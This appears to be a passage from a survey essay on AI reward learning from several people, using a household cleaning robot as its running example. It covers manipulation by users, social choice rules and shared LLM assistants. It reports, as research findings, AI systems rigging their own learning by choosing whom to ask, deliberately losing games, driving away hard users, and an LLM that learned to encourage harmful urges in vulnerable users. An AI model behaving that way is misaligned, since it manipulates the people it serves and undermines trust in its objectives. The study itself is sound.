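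### More weight for whoever talks most

The easiest weights to use in a weighted sum are each user's share of the feedback. If Ana has given ten answers, the visitor gets the medium mode by giving 14 answers and the quick mode by giving 31, although nobody's preferences have changed. Pooled learning amounts to a vote and is even easier to sway. When the choice is only between quiet and quick, a visitor who says "quick" every time can cancel Ana's ten answers with eight of their own.

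In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter, and within a day pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) attribute this partly to how extreme the pranksters' messages were and partly to how many they sent.

The robot can instead give each person a fixed weight and learn each reward function separately. Extra answers from one person then only make the estimate of that person's reward more precise. But the visitor can still exaggerate. If the visitor says "quick" 98% of the time, rather than the honest 73%, the robot estimates that they prefer quick by 3.9, which is enough to make quick score higher than quiet in the sum.

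### Assistance games with several people

In an ordinary assistance game, the person has no reason to mislead the robot, because both receive the same payoff. A multi-principal assistance game has N people, each with a private reward function, and one robot that tries to maximise some measure of their joint welfare, such as the sum of their rewards or the reward of whoever is worst off. The robot's goal therefore differs from each person's.

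In the version closest to reward learning, each person first acts while the robot watches. The robot then estimates the reward functions and acts for everyone. Person h cares about both stages:

$$U_h = c\,R_h(\text{own actions}) + R_h(\text{robot's later actions})$$

The number c measures how much the first stage matters compared with the second. If c is close to 0, the demonstrations matter only as messages to the robot, and people will demonstrate whatever makes the robot serve them best.

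Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper with the same main title, apply a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A procedure is straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a straightforward procedure without chance either allows only two outcomes or lets one person choose. In 1978 he showed that a straightforward procedure that uses chance must be a lottery over procedures of roughly these two kinds. So if the robot has three modes and no owner, the best thing to show it will sometimes depend on what other people have shown.

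*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the household. Suppose Ana cares only about quietness and Ben only about speed, each with a weight of 1. A balanced mode scores 0.5 on both features, and a quiet mode scores 0.75 on quietness and 0 on speed. If both people are honest, the robot chooses the balanced mode because its total is 1, compared with 0.75 for the quiet mode, and Ana gets 0.5. But if Ana pretends to dislike speed, with a weight of −1, the balanced mode's total drops to 0.5. The robot then chooses the quiet mode, which gives Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.

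Having only two modes doesn't guarantee honest reports either. If the robot adds up the reported strengths of preference, each user does best by claiming the strongest preference they can. When all users do this, adding up the reports is equivalent to taking a vote.

The owner rule passes Gibbard's test, since Ana can't gain by misleading a robot that already obeys her. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a version of the theorem to show that, with k people, any method that never rewards misreporting can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward. For an owner rule, the worst case occurs when the owner's favourite option is worthless to everyone else.

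A lottery is another option that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. If the robot chose between Ana and the visitor with a fair coin, Ana's expected reward would be 1 and the visitor's 0.5. The total would be 1.5, compared with 2 if the robot always chose quiet. Following the current speaker works like this lottery if chance determines who speaks, but people can usually choose when to speak.

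### The bandit apprentice game

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues also studied a simpler game based on the bandit problem. Each person knows what every option is worth to them, and these values add up to 1. In every round, the robot either lets someone choose an option or chooses one itself. It sees what people choose but not how much they enjoy it.

Finding the option with the highest total value is hard even if everyone is honest. Suppose the options quiet, medium and quick are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. Medium has the highest total, 0.8, but if both people always choose their favourite, the robot never sees either of them choose it. A robot that watches first and then commits to an option has no regret with one perfectly rational person, but with several such people its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

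One remedy is for the robot to carry out a person's choice only the first time they make it. The person then has to move on to their second choice, then their third, which reveals their whole ranking. If there are M options, the best possible welfare is then at most √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, up to a constant factor.

The game also makes lying costly, because people have to live with the options they choose. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues proved that every procedure becomes straightforward if

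$$c > \frac{\text{largest possible reward}}{\text{smallest gap between the best option and a worse one}}$$

The visitor's largest reward is 1, and the smallest gap, between quick and medium, is 0.4. Pretending to prefer another mode loses the visitor at least 0.4 per clean they control and gains them at most 1 per clean the robot later decides. The visitor therefore has no reason to lie if they control at least 2.5 cleans for every one the robot later decides, or about 71% of the total. This assumes they must pretend on every clean they control. If the robot goes by each person's most frequent choice, faking half of them may be enough, which would raise the required ratio to about five.

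Smaller stakes also reduce the incentive to lie. For three people voting on three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third at c = 0 to a ninth at c = 1. In a simulated grid world, however, a strategic person became honest only when c was above 100.

### When people arrive one after another

The bandit game lets people take control in turn, and its guarantee covers strategies that respond to what earlier people did, so a change of user doesn't invalidate the guarantee by itself. The difficulty is that c varies from person to person.

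The robot's permanent users have the most reason to mislead it. Ana will live with the robot for years. If she controls ten cleans and the robot then decides a thousand, her c is about 0.01, far below 2.5. A visitor who leaves in an hour has little to gain by lying, because they have almost no stake in what the robot does next week.

Users also lose nothing by answering a question, whereas they do lose something by running the robot in a mode they dislike. The robot could attach that loss to answers by cleaning in whichever mode the speaker names, and using the sum only when nobody is in charge. But then Ana, sitting in the study, loses 2 units each time the visitor honestly says "quick". The proof leaves out her loss because it counts only what liars lose by lying.

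The theorem also assumes that the robot learns from everyone before it commits. A visitor who arrives afterwards has no influence unless the robot starts learning again.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, deal with people who give feedback repeatedly and want lasting influence. Each person reports the probability p̂ that one response is better than another, and the system later finds out which one was, so that p is 1 or 0. It then updates that person's weight:

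$$w_{t+1} = w_t\left(1-\eta\,(\hat p-p)^2\right)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. On average, people lose the least weight by reporting what they actually believe, so honesty is the best way to keep their influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extend the method to one person's feedback per round, which is close to a session with changes of user. Their examples are questions such as whether a road was congested, which road sensors can settle afterwards. No sensor can settle whether quiet is better than quick. Using the majority's opinion instead would penalise the minority, as trust scores do.

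### Combining separate rewards and charging for influence

Park and colleagues first learn a reward function for each person and then combine them with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

$$\text{combined reward} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

This approaches the ordinary average as α approaches 0, and the reward of whoever is worst off as α becomes very negative. For Ana and the visitor, the average favours quiet, but α = −1 favours medium, which scores 0.86 against 0.57 for quiet and 0.38 for quick. So a negative α protects Ana much as a limit on her losses would, but it also protects the visitor.

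A rule that favors the worst-off person also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example by Park and colleagues, people divide 100% between two answers. One person wants a 60–40 split and everyone else wants 20–80. The rule takes the lowest share that anyone gives to each answer, then rescales, which produces 33–67. If the first person reports 87–13 instead, the result is the 60–40 split they wanted, however many people are on the other side.

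Kleine Buening and colleagues make manipulation harder by estimating each person's weights and taking the median for each feature. If two residents prefer quiet by 2 and a visitor prefers quick by 1, the median is a preference for quiet by 2, even if the visitor claims to prefer quick by 100. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per person. But like pooled learning, the median can overlook strong preferences that are real. The guarantee against manipulation also requires that the system can adjust each feature independently, which a robot that gets louder as it speeds up can't do.

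Park and colleagues propose payments based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss that their input causes to others. Suppose the robot chooses between quiet and quick by adding up the reported rewards, and Ana prefers quiet by 2 while the visitor prefers quick by 1. If both report honestly, quiet wins and Ana pays 1, which is what the visitor loses. If the visitor claimed to prefer quick by 3, quick would win, but the visitor would pay 2 for something worth 1 to them.

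In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) showed that this still works approximately when the system has to estimate people's rewards from Bradley–Terry comparisons. They simulated an electricity market that pays households to adjust their heating. After 1,000 comparisons per household, a household could gain up to 0.22 by overstating its costs if the market paid the costs it inferred, but at most 0.03 with VCG payments. However, few people would answer 1,000 questions about cleaning or want to pay for quiet in their own home.

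### Can the robot compare Ana's 2 with the visitor's 1?

The sums above are meaningful only if a unit of reward means the same for both people. We can't confirm this from their answers, because a strong preference and a high β affect the answers in the same way. The visitor's 1 could be a 4 with β = 0.25, in which case quick would have the higher total. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) adds that a small improvement and a vital one can produce identical choice frequencies, and that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. In its experiments, the Bradley–Terry model poorly predicted the strengths people reported when asked directly.

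The philosophical objection is older. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people" (quoted in List, 2002, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*). Kenneth Arrow took the same view in his founding work on social choice.

List distinguishes comparing people's gains from comparing their reward levels, and the rules above require different comparisons. Summing rewards requires comparing only gains, because adding 5 to all of Ana's rewards doesn't change which mode has the highest total. A rule that protects the worst-off person requires comparing levels, and it would switch from medium to quick after the same change because someone else would be worst off. The speaker and owner rules require neither kind of comparison.

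One way to get a common scale is to set each person's least favourite option to 0 and their favourite to 1. The sum then favours medium, by 1.2 to 1. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues instead make each person's values add up to 1. Both methods give someone with a mild preference as much influence as someone with a strong one, such as a person with a migraine.

Money is another possible scale. Landolt and colleagues suggest offering people the same outcome with two different payments. How often a person picks the larger payment reveals their β, which can then be used to measure the strength of their other preferences in money. But the same sum can matter much more to a poor person than to a rich one.

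*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) avoids numerical rewards by having users mark options as liked, disliked or neutral and give their reasons. The robot then weighs the arguments, so someone still has to decide how much each one counts.

The main argument for comparing people's preferences is that there are few good options otherwise. Arrow proved that no procedure can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few minimal conditions. The theorem no longer applies if the procedure can compare strengths or levels across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that most researchers in the field have moved beyond the early negative interpretations of the theorem. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that social choice doesn't strictly require comparisons of welfare, but defends a broader version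 of the claim that it does.

People also make such comparisons all the time, as when a cook leaves out a dish because one guest finds it revolting and another only mildly likes it. List agrees with Robbins that observation alone can't settle these comparisons, but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares them to translation, where several schemes may fit everything a speaker does and people choose one by convention. For rewards, a household could agree that certain situations matter equally to everyone, or that some visible sign, such as covering one's ears, means the same for each person.

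The comparison doesn't have to be exact. Quiet has the highest sum if the visitor's unit is worth less than 1.33 of Ana's, medium if it is worth between 1.33 and 3, and quick if it is worth more than 3. So a household can settle on quiet even if it agrees only that the visitor's unit is worth between half of Ana's and slightly more than hers.

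## When the learner can influence who gives the feedback

The rules for weighing Ana's wishes against other people's all assumed that the robot has no influence over who gives feedback. But a robot that acts and learns in the same session can have that influence. It can ask its question now, while Ana has the controls, or wait an hour until Ben is home. If one of them wants something easier to deliver, the robot can score higher by asking that person.

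*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when a learner has this incentive and how much reward it will give up as a result. The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent for career advice.

### The child and the two parents

The child is unsure between the reward function R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, and R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child can get 10 units of reward under R_B but only 1 under R_D. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts whichever career that parent names.

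A history, h_n, is the complete record of the learner's n actions and what it observed after each one. A learning process, ρ, is a map from complete histories to probability distributions over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The child has four possible histories, one for each combination of parent and answer. Both histories in which the parent answers "banker" give R_B a probability of 1.

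This definition is so broad that it covers an AI that writes down its own reward function and then reads it back, as the blog post *Learning and manipulating learning* points out. Armstrong and colleagues therefore add two conditions that separate learning from choosing.

The stricter condition is that the reward function depends only on facts outside the learner's control. Let μ be an environment, meaning a full description of how the world would respond to any action, and let ξ be the learner's prior over environments. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that, for every history,

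$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The learner then only has to find out which environment it is in, and this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

The weaker condition is that the learner can't shift the result on average. Write e(h_n) for the average of the reward functions after history h_n, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point h_m in the session, the expected value

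$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\;e(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy π the learner could follow. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. Looking at a coin that has already landed meets the condition, since the expected chance of heads stays at one half whether the learner looks or not. Turning the coin over to show heads doesn't.

The child's rule can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

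| The child's belief | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent 50–50 | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

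In the first row, either parent can reveal a fact that the child doesn't yet know. In the last row, the child picks a career by picking a parent. In the middle row, neither choice of parent favours banking on average, but the child still isn't learning a fact about the world. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father doctor. Asking the mother makes R_B certain, so the rule η would have to assign R_B to that environment. Asking the father makes R_D certain, so η would also have to assign R_D to it, and no rule can do both.

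### How the conditions are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the learner's actions can't change the expected value of facts outside its control. Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal for both.

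For the child in the middle row, the construction uses the reward function 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D if both parents would say "banker", and an even mixture of R_B and R_D if they would disagree. After hearing "banker" from the mother, the child can't tell these cases apart, and the average of the two reward functions is exactly R_B. The child therefore behaves like someone learning a fact, but if both parents would say "banker", that fact is a reward function that neither of them proposed, because it penalises success as a doctor.

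An unriggable learner can still do a lot of damage. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A robot that took Ben's orders on Ana's evenings and Ana's on Ben's would have the same fault, even though each of them would still decide half the time.

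Riggable learners can do worse than this. Suppose the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 unit under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 unit under both R_B and R_D.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They proved that a learner with an unriggable process never does it when it acts optimally. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the optimal policy do it. So a riggable learner might behave well with its current reward functions and badly with different ones, even if the structure of its learning process stays the same.

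### Learning from what a person would have said

The designer can remove the learner's influence by defining the reward function in terms of what would have happened under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with instructions about an envelope. An agent told to "Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago" has nothing to manipulate. If the instruction refers to what will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what would have been there had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own message.

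Formally, the designer picks a default policy π and gives each environment the distribution of reward functions that π would have led to:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. If the child's default is to ask the mother, the correct career is whatever she would say, and the father's answer matters only as evidence about hers.

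Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid of twelve squares using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The agent starts one step from the father, the money and the stethoscope, and two steps from the mother. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to consider the two reward functions equally likely. The researchers compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one whose default was to ask the mother, and judged both by the mother's answer.

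| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent 50–50 answers | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, 50–50 | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

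In the first row, the ordinary learner can already predict the mother's answer with certainty, but it still walks over to ask her because only her actual answer can change its reward function. In the second, it avoids asking because either parent's answer would commit it to the less rewarding career. By its own calculation it earns 4.9 there, which is half of 10, minus the penalty for one step, so its training would look successful to anyone who monitored only that score.

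The size of the counterfactual learner's lead depends on treating the mother's answer as correct, which is the standard this learner was built to meet. The experiment is better evidence that the ordinary learner behaves oddly, since walking across the grid to hear a known answer is wasteful by any standard.

The counterfactual method also has practical drawbacks. If the agent departs from the default policy, it never observes the answer that defines its reward, so it needs a good model of what the person would have said. The designer has to get the default right in advance. Letting people modify the learning process while it runs would help when the designer has made a mistake, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that such a process will almost certainly be riggable.

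### Waiting for Ben

Suppose that the cleaning robot's battery always lasts through a quick clean but runs out during half of the quiet ones. A quiet clean that stops halfway is worth nothing to Ana, so quiet cleaning is now worth 1 to her on average instead of 2. The robot has time for ten cleans this evening. It stays on its dock until it has asked someone which mode to use, then treats that person's reward function as correct for the whole evening. Ana is in charge now, and Ben takes over after the time for two cleans has passed. Each skipped clean leaves dust that costs both of them 1 unit. (Ignore mistaken answers for the moment.)

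| Plan | Score by the reward function the robot adopts | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Ana, clean quietly ten times | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask Ana, ignore her, clean quickly ten times | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Wait for Ben, clean quickly eight times | 14 | −2 | 14 |

The robot scores highest by waiting for Ben. Both people would have been better off if it had asked Ana straight away and then ignored her, so waiting sacrifices reward with certainty. Waiting for Ben would be worthwhile for up to three cleans. With a reliable battery, asking Ana would score 20, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

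Mistaken answers weaken the effect but don't remove it. If the robot starts at even odds, one answer from Ana raises its belief in "quiet by 2" to 79% on average, while one from Ben lowers it to 21%. In an unriggable process, the two averages would be equal.

The robot may behave like this without recognising Ben, because it has learned over many evenings that it scores better when it asks later. Rohin Shah described the general problem in the discussion quoted in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. If designers train the part that chooses actions but leave the part that infers rewards fixed, the first part can learn facts that let it steer the second. Here, the trained part has in effect learned that there are two users, although the fixed part still makes the single-user assumption.

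Shah argued that an optimal policy for an assistance game can't rig the learning relative to the game's prior, because it maximises expected reward under that prior. This is right for a game with one fixed reward parameter. A robot that planned entirely on the belief that it had a single user would expect the same answer now or later, so it would ask now and save the dust. But Shah acknowledged that the policy would be suboptimal if the reward could change during an episode.

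Recognising both users solves only part of the problem. Suppose the robot knows exactly what Ana and Ben each want, and its objective is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{Ana}} & \text{if it asks Ana}\\ R_{\text{Ben}} & \text{if it asks Ben}\end{cases}$$

This is a single fixed reward function, and the robot has nothing left to learn. It still scores 14 by waiting for Ben and 10 by asking Ana. Rigging a learning process and honestly maximising a badly chosen reward function can therefore produce the same behaviour. The blog post makes the same point with an AI that gets the human to say "death" because death is easier to provide than cake.

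A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a related objection to the definitions. If the reward function is fixed in advance as the amount the human teacher smiles, the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. I think the objection is sound, because uninfluenceability stops the agent from affecting which reward function it learns but doesn't help if that function rewards the wrong thing.

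For the household, a workable default would be to ask whoever has the controls at six o'clock. If that is Ana, the robot gains nothing by waiting for Ben. A default of asking every hour would let Ben's preferences count once he takes over, provided he would have taken over anyway. Fixed weights for Ana and Ben also remove the incentive. Weights based on each person's share of the answers are riggable, however, because the robot can raise Ben's share by asking him more often.

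A learner may have good reason to choose whom to ask, such as to get the most informative answer. This is harmless if all the teachers are reporting on the same reward function. Rules based on certainty need more care because they can give the learner a reason to stay uncertain. *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an AI that must accept a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that the guard tells the truth. If it is 98% sure and expects an inconvenient answer, it does best to stop investigating. Similarly, a robot that had to obey Ana once it was 99% sure the voice was hers could gain by listening less closely.

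### Losing the users who are harder to serve

A system can also change who its users are by serving some of them badly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, using a simulated news service that predicted which article each reader would click. Readers came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. The service could therefore become more accurate by losing readers who were hard to predict, as well as by improving its predictions.

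A short-sighted learner has no direct incentive to drive readers away, because the benefit comes later. But Krueger and colleagues showed that an extra layer of training can restore the incentive. They trained 20 copies of the recommender side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. This selects for any behavior that makes the future audience easier to predict, even if each copy is trained only on the current click. With this selection, accuracy rose faster and the audience changed faster, typically shrinking to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. The audience was bound to drift in this simulation, so the result shows only that selection can speed up the drift.

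Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A learner that can't choose its users can still treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users described harmful urges to a therapy chatbot, and some approved when it encouraged those urges. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Mixing in safety training or using another model to filter conversations helped in some settings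 and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. The result, though from simulated users, shows that a model can behave well on average while treating a few people very differently.

### Decision processes with a changing reward function

So far, Ana's and Ben's preferences have stayed the same and only the person in charge has changed. Carroll and colleagues study the opposite case, in which one person's reward function changes and the machine can influence it. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, as

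$$M=\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that the next world state is s′ and the person's next cognitive state is θ′, so an action can change both.

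In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing the theories at −100 and the AI doing nothing at 10. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates seeing them at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, showing him the theories at every step totals −100 + 100 = 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. An AI that maximises this total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

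Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function evolve differently than it would under inaction. They compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Notion | How it judges what the AI does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
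| Final reward | By the reward function at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | By the reward function at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the AI may not alter the natural evolution | Often permits little beyond inaction |
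| Myopic reward | By the next step only | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction, with no further improvement possible for one at no cost to the others | May permit only inaction |

An AI that maximises a person's initial reward gains nothing from changing the standard used to judge it, but it can still change the person as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would hate the life. Maximising his initial reward turns him into a poet who no longer wants to be one.

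All eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be very useful. Shortening the planning horizon isn't a general solution. It gives the learner less time to benefit from influence, but it also leaves out long-term harms, such as the trust a site loses through clickbait.

Ratings alone may not be enough to decide which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that nudges Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired and welcomes them once she has energy. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudges and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. A formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases the same way.

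Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment* and argue that influence is unavoidable, because people form preferences partly through using technology and even through answering questions about what they want. They propose governing this influence, for example by checking that people endorse the changes in their preferences on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises personalised assistants for taking a user's currently inferred preferences as the target and not allowing for the user to change.

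### When someone else takes over

The definition of a DR-MDP allows the reward functions to belong to different people. If θ is Ana's reward function before a handover and Ben's afterwards, real-time reward means following the current speaker. It rewards a robot for bringing in whichever user is easier to serve, just as it rewards converting Bob.

A theorem by Carroll and colleagues shows how strong this incentive can become in simple cases with two reward functions and one irreversible switch between them. If the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, real-time reward favours the switch whenever the horizon is long enough. With the weak battery, the robot earns 2 per clean from Ben and 1 from Ana, so over enough evenings it would gain from getting Ana to hand over the controls for good, however large the one-off loss of reward.

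Some of the difficulties are milder when one person replaces another than when one person's preferences change. After Bob's conversion, nobody is left who holds his old view, but Ana can still object after Ben takes over. The robot can also ask Ben what he wants before he is in charge, but it can't ask the believer Bob might become. And Ben's preferences aren't suspect, because the robot didn't create them, though it may have put him in charge.

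The constrained real-time notion is more practical for a household cleaning robot than for an assistant that talks to Bob every day. The assistant can hardly avoid changing Bob's views, so forbidding all influence leaves it little to do. The robot can usually do its work without affecting who comes home when. It could serve whoever is in charge, as long as it didn't delay questions, summon people or persuade anyone to hand over control.

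ParetoUD also permits more here. Ana and Ben both prefer a clean in either mode to a dusty floor, so the robot doesn't have to stay on its dock. ParetoUD rules out waiting for Ben, since cleaning quickly from the start is better for both of them. But it allows both ten quiet cleans and ten quick ones, and choosing between them still requires a rule for weighing Ana's preferences against Ben's.

But the argument for final reward gets weaker. People sometimes judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, which is a reason to trust Bob's or Diana's later view over their earlier one. That reason doesn't apply to Ben, whose view comes later than Ana's only because he took over later.

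The constrained notion is hardest to apply to gradual effects. If the quiet cleans keep failing, Ana may give up on the robot and leave it to Ben, as readers abandoned the simulated news service. Whether the robot has influenced this handover depends on the baseline it is compared with. A robot that never cleans is a poor baseline, because Ana and Ben would both soon stop using it. A household could instead use a robot that follows a fixed timetable and asks whoever is there for feedback.

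## Language-model assistants shared by several people

A language-model assistant in a team channel may receive messages from dozens of people in a day, but the chat software puts a name on every message, so the assistant rarely has to work out who is speaking. It is harder to keep track of who expressed each preference and to decide whose to follow when two preferences conflict.

### ChatGPT group chats and Claude Tag

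OpenAI began testing group chats on 13 November 2025 and released them worldwide a week later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), people could invite up to twenty others by link, and ChatGPT followed the conversation and decided when to reply. A group could write custom instructions for its chat. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory there and saved no new memories, so what it had learned about a member in private could not affect the group chat, and the group chat could not affect that member's private chats.

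OpenAI is retiring the feature. Since 9 July 2026, nobody has been able to create or join a group chat, as OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* explains. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, but people elsewhere can still write in them for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on.

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice about memory. Its *Introducing Claude Tag* (23 June 2026) describes a single Claude in each Slack channel that works with everyone there and remembers what it learns. Anyone in the channel can redirect a task that a colleague started. In one example, Jordan asks for a summary of what is still open before a launch. Four minutes later, Sam tells Claude to add some vendor quotes. Claude adds them, which does no harm because the two requests are compatible.

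Claude's notes belong to the channel, and Anthropic states that channel memory "isn't organized by person". Any member can save, read or correct a note. (Direct messages have separate notes, and Claude reads some notes from public channels across the whole workspace.) Suppose Ana and Ben instructed their cleaning robot through such a channel. If Ana asked Claude to remember that the robot should clean quietly, the note would also apply when Ben asked for a clean. If Ben changed the note, the change would apply to Ana too. For stored preferences, Claude would in effect follow whoever spoke last. A note could presumably name the person it concerns, since channel notes already record things like who owns what, but only if someone thought to include the name.

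The product does distinguish between members when it controls access to outside accounts. According to Anthropic, Claude can use a member's own connected services in a channel, but only for that member's requests and with their permission.

Claude can also join a conversation without being asked. Since August it has used the channel's context, its memory and any standing instructions to judge when to do so, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026). An assistant that chooses when to join also affects who is there to react, much like a robot that chooses between asking Ana now and asking Ben later.

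### Conversation, memory and training

If Ana tells an assistant that she wants short answers, her preference can have an effect in three places.

The first is the current conversation. The model rereads her message before each reply and adjusts its answers to it. The model itself doesn't change permanently, and no software fits an explicit reward function. Her name is on the message, so Ben's arrival needn't cause confusion. But the effect lasts only as long as the model can see the message. For example, when someone brings Claude into a long Slack thread partway through, it receives only part of the thread, which may leave out an early request.

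The assistant can also save a note and load it into later conversations. ChatGPT's personal memory does this for a single account, and OpenAI lets the user correct its contents. With a saved note, Ana doesn't have to repeat herself when she returns, but the assistant might apply her note to somebody else.

Even with one user, memory of this kind is unreliable when the user never states the preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four people who each used an assistant for 99 sessions. They had preferences about how it should behave, such as whether it should confirm before acting, but expressed them only by reacting to what it did. Three memory systems that retrieved relevant past material did no better than having no memory. A fourth, which kept its notes in files, chose the right behaviour more often but also applied preferences in the wrong context,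 such as using a work preference in personal matters. All four did poorly when a preference changed. Each assistant had only one user, so none of these mistakes came from mixing up users.

Finally, a company can use feedback to train a later model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual training objective fits a pooled reward. Ana's thumbs up then has a tiny effect on the answers everyone receives months later, and Ben can't undo it by telling the assistant he disagrees.

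These routes need different remedies. A reward model with personal weights could help in training, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from reading the wrong person's note.

### Instructions from several people at once

Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench to measure how well models serve several people in one conversation, and ran it on 26 models. The models' chat formats have one role each for the system's instructions, the user and the assistant, but no separate roles for different users. The researchers therefore put everyone's messages in the user role and labeled each with the sender's name.

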